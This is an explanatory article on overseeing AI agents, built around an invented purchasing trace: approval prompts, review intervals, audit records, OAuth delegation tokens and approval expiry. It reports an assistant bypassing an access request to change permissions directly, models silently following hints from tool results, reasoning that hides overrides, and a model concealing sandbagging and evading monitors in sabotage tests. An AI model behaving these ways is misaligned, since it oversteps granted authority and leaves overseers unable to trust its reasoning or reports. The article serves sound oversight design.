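When a model chose which actions needed approval, people saw eight fewer prompts but saved only about 22 seconds, because they spent longer on each one that remained. The model sent all seven unrequested actions for approval, and people approved 46% of them on average. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't say that it went beyond the task. When a prompt shows Dana a risky action, it should therefore also tell her why the action needs her attention.

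The people who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to review every action. The study doesn't establish why, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions. A spending limit or a ban on contacting suppliers would settle more decisions in advance than a general instruction to ask.

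Reviewing afterwards takes no time during the run and suits work that Dana can reverse, such as edits to her shortlist. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) discussed it more than any other form of oversight, and seldom watched their agents in real time. But people reviewing finished work also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

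More information can make people's oversight of agents worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants felt overwhelmed by long records of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. An interface meant to help them made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

A harness can also stop for review at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that stopped either at chosen points during a task or only at the end. Stopping during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it, because they could correct an error before the agent built more work on it.

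A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a review takes c seconds, each of the agent's steps takes s seconds, and each step has a small chance e of an error that forces the agent to redo everything since that step. If Dana reviews every k steps, the cost per step is approximately

```
c/k  +  e·s·(k + 1)/2        lowest near  k = √( 2c / (e·s) )
```

If a review takes 20 seconds, a step takes 30 seconds and 4% of steps have errors, reviews and repeated work take the least time when Dana reviews about every six steps. They then take about 7.5 seconds per step, compared with 21 seconds if she reviews every step. If errors become four times as common, she should review about twice as often.

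The formula assumes that Dana notices every error at the next review and that the agent can redo the work. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing suppliers, so the agent can search the web for several steps between reviews. They don't hold for placing the order or emailing a supplier, which each need their own approval prompt wherever they fall in the sequence.

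## Records that show who decided what

Weeks after the boxes arrive, the finance team might ask Dana why the company paid $430 when her limit was $400. The order confirmation lists the boxes, the price and the address, but not who chose them. To find out, a reviewer needs the trace, the ordered record of the agent's run.

### What a trace needs to hold

A log of calls and results shows what happened. To separate Dana's choices from the agent's, the harness also has to save her exact words, each version of the plan, the memories the agent retrieved, what each permission prompt showed her and how she answered. This invented trace covers her purchase:

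| Time | Entry | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Request: "Reorder our boxes, $400 at most, here by 16 October." | Dana |
| 09:02 | Memory retrieved: procedure for ordering boxes, which the agent saved in July | Agent |
| 09:03 | Plan, version 1: order 500 of the same boxes from the last supplier | Agent |
| 09:05 | Plan, version 2: adds "stop if there are more than 200 in stock" | Dana added the limit and approved the rest |
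| 09:06 | `check_stock` returns 120; `find_last_order` returns Northfield, 40 cm boxes | Agent, following version 2 |
| 09:07 | `find_product` returns "40 cm box discontinued. 45 cm box available: 500 for $430" | Northfield set the size and price on offer |
| 09:15 | Message: "Take the 45 cm boxes, $430 is fine." Plan, version 3 | Dana |
| 09:16 | Prompt A: 500 boxes (45 cm), $430, deliver to Mill Lane | Agent, using Northfield's default address |
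| 09:18 | Refusal of prompt A: "That's the old warehouse. Use Canal Road." | Dana |
| 09:19 | Prompt B: the same order to Canal Road. Approval, valid for 10 minutes | Dana |
| 09:20 | `create_order` matches prompt B and returns order 9127 | Agent made the call; harness checked it |
| 09:20 | `get_order` returns order 9127 with the same details | Agent |

The finance team can see that Dana accepted the higher price herself, after Northfield discontinued the smaller box. It is less clear that she chose the quantity, because the agent proposed 500 and she approved it along with the rest of version 2, perhaps without thinking about it. The trace should therefore record proposals and approvals separately.

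A single call can also combine several people's decisions, so the harness should link each argument to its origin:

```
create_order
  item       45 cm box     Northfield offered it, Dana accepted (09:15)
  quantity   500           agent proposed it, Dana approved (09:05)
  total      $430          Northfield set it, Dana accepted (09:15)
  address    Canal Road    Dana (09:18)
```

The trace also needs any calls that a script made outside the conversation, and the shortened history that the model received after compaction.

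With these entries, a reviewer can check what the agent knew before it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examined agents this way in ten combinations of model and harness. The agents often failed because they investigated too little or acted too soon, and some carried on when the researchers withheld the decisive information. In Dana's trace, the stock count comes before the order, so the agent had the number, but the trace can't prove that the agent used it. *From Evidence to Action* has the same limit, since it measures the evidence an agent could see, not what the model relied on.

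### Acting for a named person

Northfield and the company's own systems keep logs in addition to the trace in Dana's application. What those logs show depends on whose identity the agent uses.

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a powerful shared account. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala describes the risk from his own tests of a workplace assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that the owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. If it had been using an administrator's account, it would have succeeded, and the log would have shown a routine change by an administrator.

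The alternative is delegated authority, in which the agent acts under its own identity, on a named person's behalf, with permission for a stated action. Two existing standards from the OAuth family provide most of what this requires. OAuth lets one application use another by presenting a token instead of the user's password. This kind of token is a digital pass, separate from the tokens of text a model reads.

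*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines OAuth Token Exchange, which can identify both Dana and the agent. The harness sends an authorization server one token for Dana and another for the agent. If the server accepts the combination, it returns a new token that names both. The standard's term for this is delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana and Northfield can't tell the agent from her.

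*RFC 9396*, "Rich Authorization Requests", by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets an application ask for permission to take a specific action, such as making one payment of a stated amount to a stated merchant. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broader, such as read access to a profile. The authorization server asks the user to agree, and the server that receives the request helps enforce the limits.

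In simplified form, a token for Dana's order could combine the two:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"},
  "exp": 1791365940,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "item": "NP-45",
    "quantity": 500,
    "max_total": "430 USD",
    "deliver_to": "Canal Road"
  }]
}
```

Here `sub` is the person, `act` is the agent acting for her and `exp` is the token's expiry time. If the purchasing agent passed the job to a delivery agent, the new token could list both agents, one nested inside the other. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information. A reviewer can use them to reconstruct the hand-over, but Northfield must base its decision on Dana and the current agent.

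The standards leave many decisions to the companies that use them. Northfield would have to define what a "purchase_order" may contain, and Dana's employer would have to decide how much she may delegate. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated agents across token types, so two companies could follow the standards and still record the same agent differently.

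### When an approval should lapse

Dana's approval at 09:19 covers 500 boxes to Canal Road. Suppose a minute later the agent reads a new sales forecast, raises the quantity to 800 and changes the address to a customer's site. Dana is still signed in and her approval is still on file, but she hasn't considered the larger cost or the new destination. If the agent could reuse her approval, the trace would wrongly show that she had approved the changed order.

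Tsipursky gives a similar example in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. An employee confirms a machinery purchase with a face scan, and the agent then finds a revised spreadsheet. The scan proves who was there, but the proposed purchase has changed. He argues that a material change to the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions should cancel the approval, and that approvals should also expire.

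In practice, the harness can store the values Dana saw and compare them with the call just before it runs:

```
run the call only if
    item, quantity and address equal the approved values
    total ≤ approved total
    the approval has not expired and no order has used it
otherwise ask again
```

The second condition lets a price drop go through without another prompt. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two sets of permissions, so developers have to write such rules for each tool. If the permission token carries the same limits, Northfield can refuse the 800 boxes even when the harness fails to.

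An identical retry after a timeout shouldn't need a second approval. In Vuppala's design, the receiving system responds to the retry with the original tracking number and creates nothing new. He also warns that the agent must not be able to approve its own actions, since the record would then be no evidence that Dana approved anything. Both columns give practitioners' advice without measured results. Tsipursky does propose a useful test, which is to have an agent quietly change one term after approval and check whether the employee notices, whether the system cancels the approval and whether an administrator can reconstruct the events.

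### How far written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The evidence is mixed on whether this part of a trace shows why the agent chose something.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment on reasoning models in which their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open models with faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%.

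Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to an agent's work. They gave 15 open models questions that people disagree about, along with signs of what the user thought. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as an email. They then calculated

```
silent adoption  =  F · (1 − V)
```

where F is the share of answers that matched the user's preference and V is the share of those matching answers whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. If F is 0.5, lowering V from 0.8 to 0.3 raises silent adoption from 10% to 35%.

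V was lower for tool results in all 15 models, by between 0.08 and 0.77. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap in only seven, and telling them somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. So an agent that reads in Dana's email that she likes Northfield could favour it without writing down why. The rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, so some matches may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced such coincidences by excluding questions on which a model took a firm position without the hint.

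Sometimes the choice seems to come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two small open models. The classifier could predict very reliably whether a model would call a tool before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the internal state towards or away from a call. This reversed up to 79% of the choices in a test, and the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The model correctly declined at first, but after the push it gave reasons for using the tool and set the volume to 100.

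Other tasks depend much more on the reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had agents move files while background events locked and unlocked them, so the agent had to work out from the history which files were locked. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with it. When the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a slightly different history, the agent followed the replacement even where its own history contradicted it.

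These findings are compatible. Whether a request needs a tool is often obvious, while the state of a lock takes several steps to work out, and the model may need to write those steps down. Both studies used small models, so the results could differ in larger ones. Even reasoning that drives an action can leave things out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases without planted hints in which a model overrode a user's explicit request and its reasoning didn't show it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents carry out the decisions they state, but draw wrong conclusions from their own reasoning.

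Newer models may make this evidence weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI had mostly instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent. They expect other companies to copy and extend Astra's design, which does more of its computation internally, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

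A reviewer can rely most on what the harness or an outside system recorded in a log that the agent can't edit. These records include Dana's messages, the arguments of each call, the text that came back, the contents of each prompt and her answers. A tool result is firm evidence of what the agent received, though the result may be false. The agent's reasoning, summaries, closing message and any "who decided" label it wrote are leads to check against those records.

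### What developers disclose

People outside a company can rarely tell how good its agent's traces are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten provide detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six more show summarised reasoning but no detailed tool traces. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they reach a usage limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't establish whether customers can monitor individual runs.

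Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that a website can verify where they came from. A supplier like Northfield could use the signature to identify the agent, but would still need something like a delegation token to learn that the agent was acting for Dana.

The researchers used public information and didn't test the products. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. Some agents may keep better records than their documentation describes, and products have changed since the cutoff.

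### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

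An agent that orders boxes probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't generally require logs to separate a person's choices from the system's. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A company could comply with the logging rules and still be unable to say who chose the quantity in an order.

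### Volume, privacy and unread records

Storing a trace is easy compared with reading it. If each of 50 steps adds 3,300 tokens, the trace has 165,000 tokens. At the rate Morph reports for newer Claude models, that is about 92,000 words, or six hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Software can read more than a person can, but running it costs money. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and describes the computing cost as significant.

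A full trace also collects private information. Dana's could contain Priya's emails, a competitor's prices and passwords that a tool returned by mistake. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the necessary personal data in tokens, and sometimes replacing names with pseudonyms. Tsipursky advises companies to agree on retention periods and access limits before they deploy an agent, and to avoid automatically keeping raw face images. A company could delete the full text of emails and web pages after a few weeks and keep the instructions, approvals and final calls for longer. A reviewer could then still see who approved the order, but might not be able to check why the agent rejected another supplier.

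Because people miss errors in long records, the harness could put the few entries where somebody set a goal, changed a limit or approved a purchase at the top, each linked to the full record. It could also send a trace to a reviewer when a system rejects a call, an approval lapses or an order exceeds a set amount. To test the record, a developer can give it to someone who wasn't involved and ask them who chose the 500 boxes, the $430 price and the Canal Road address.
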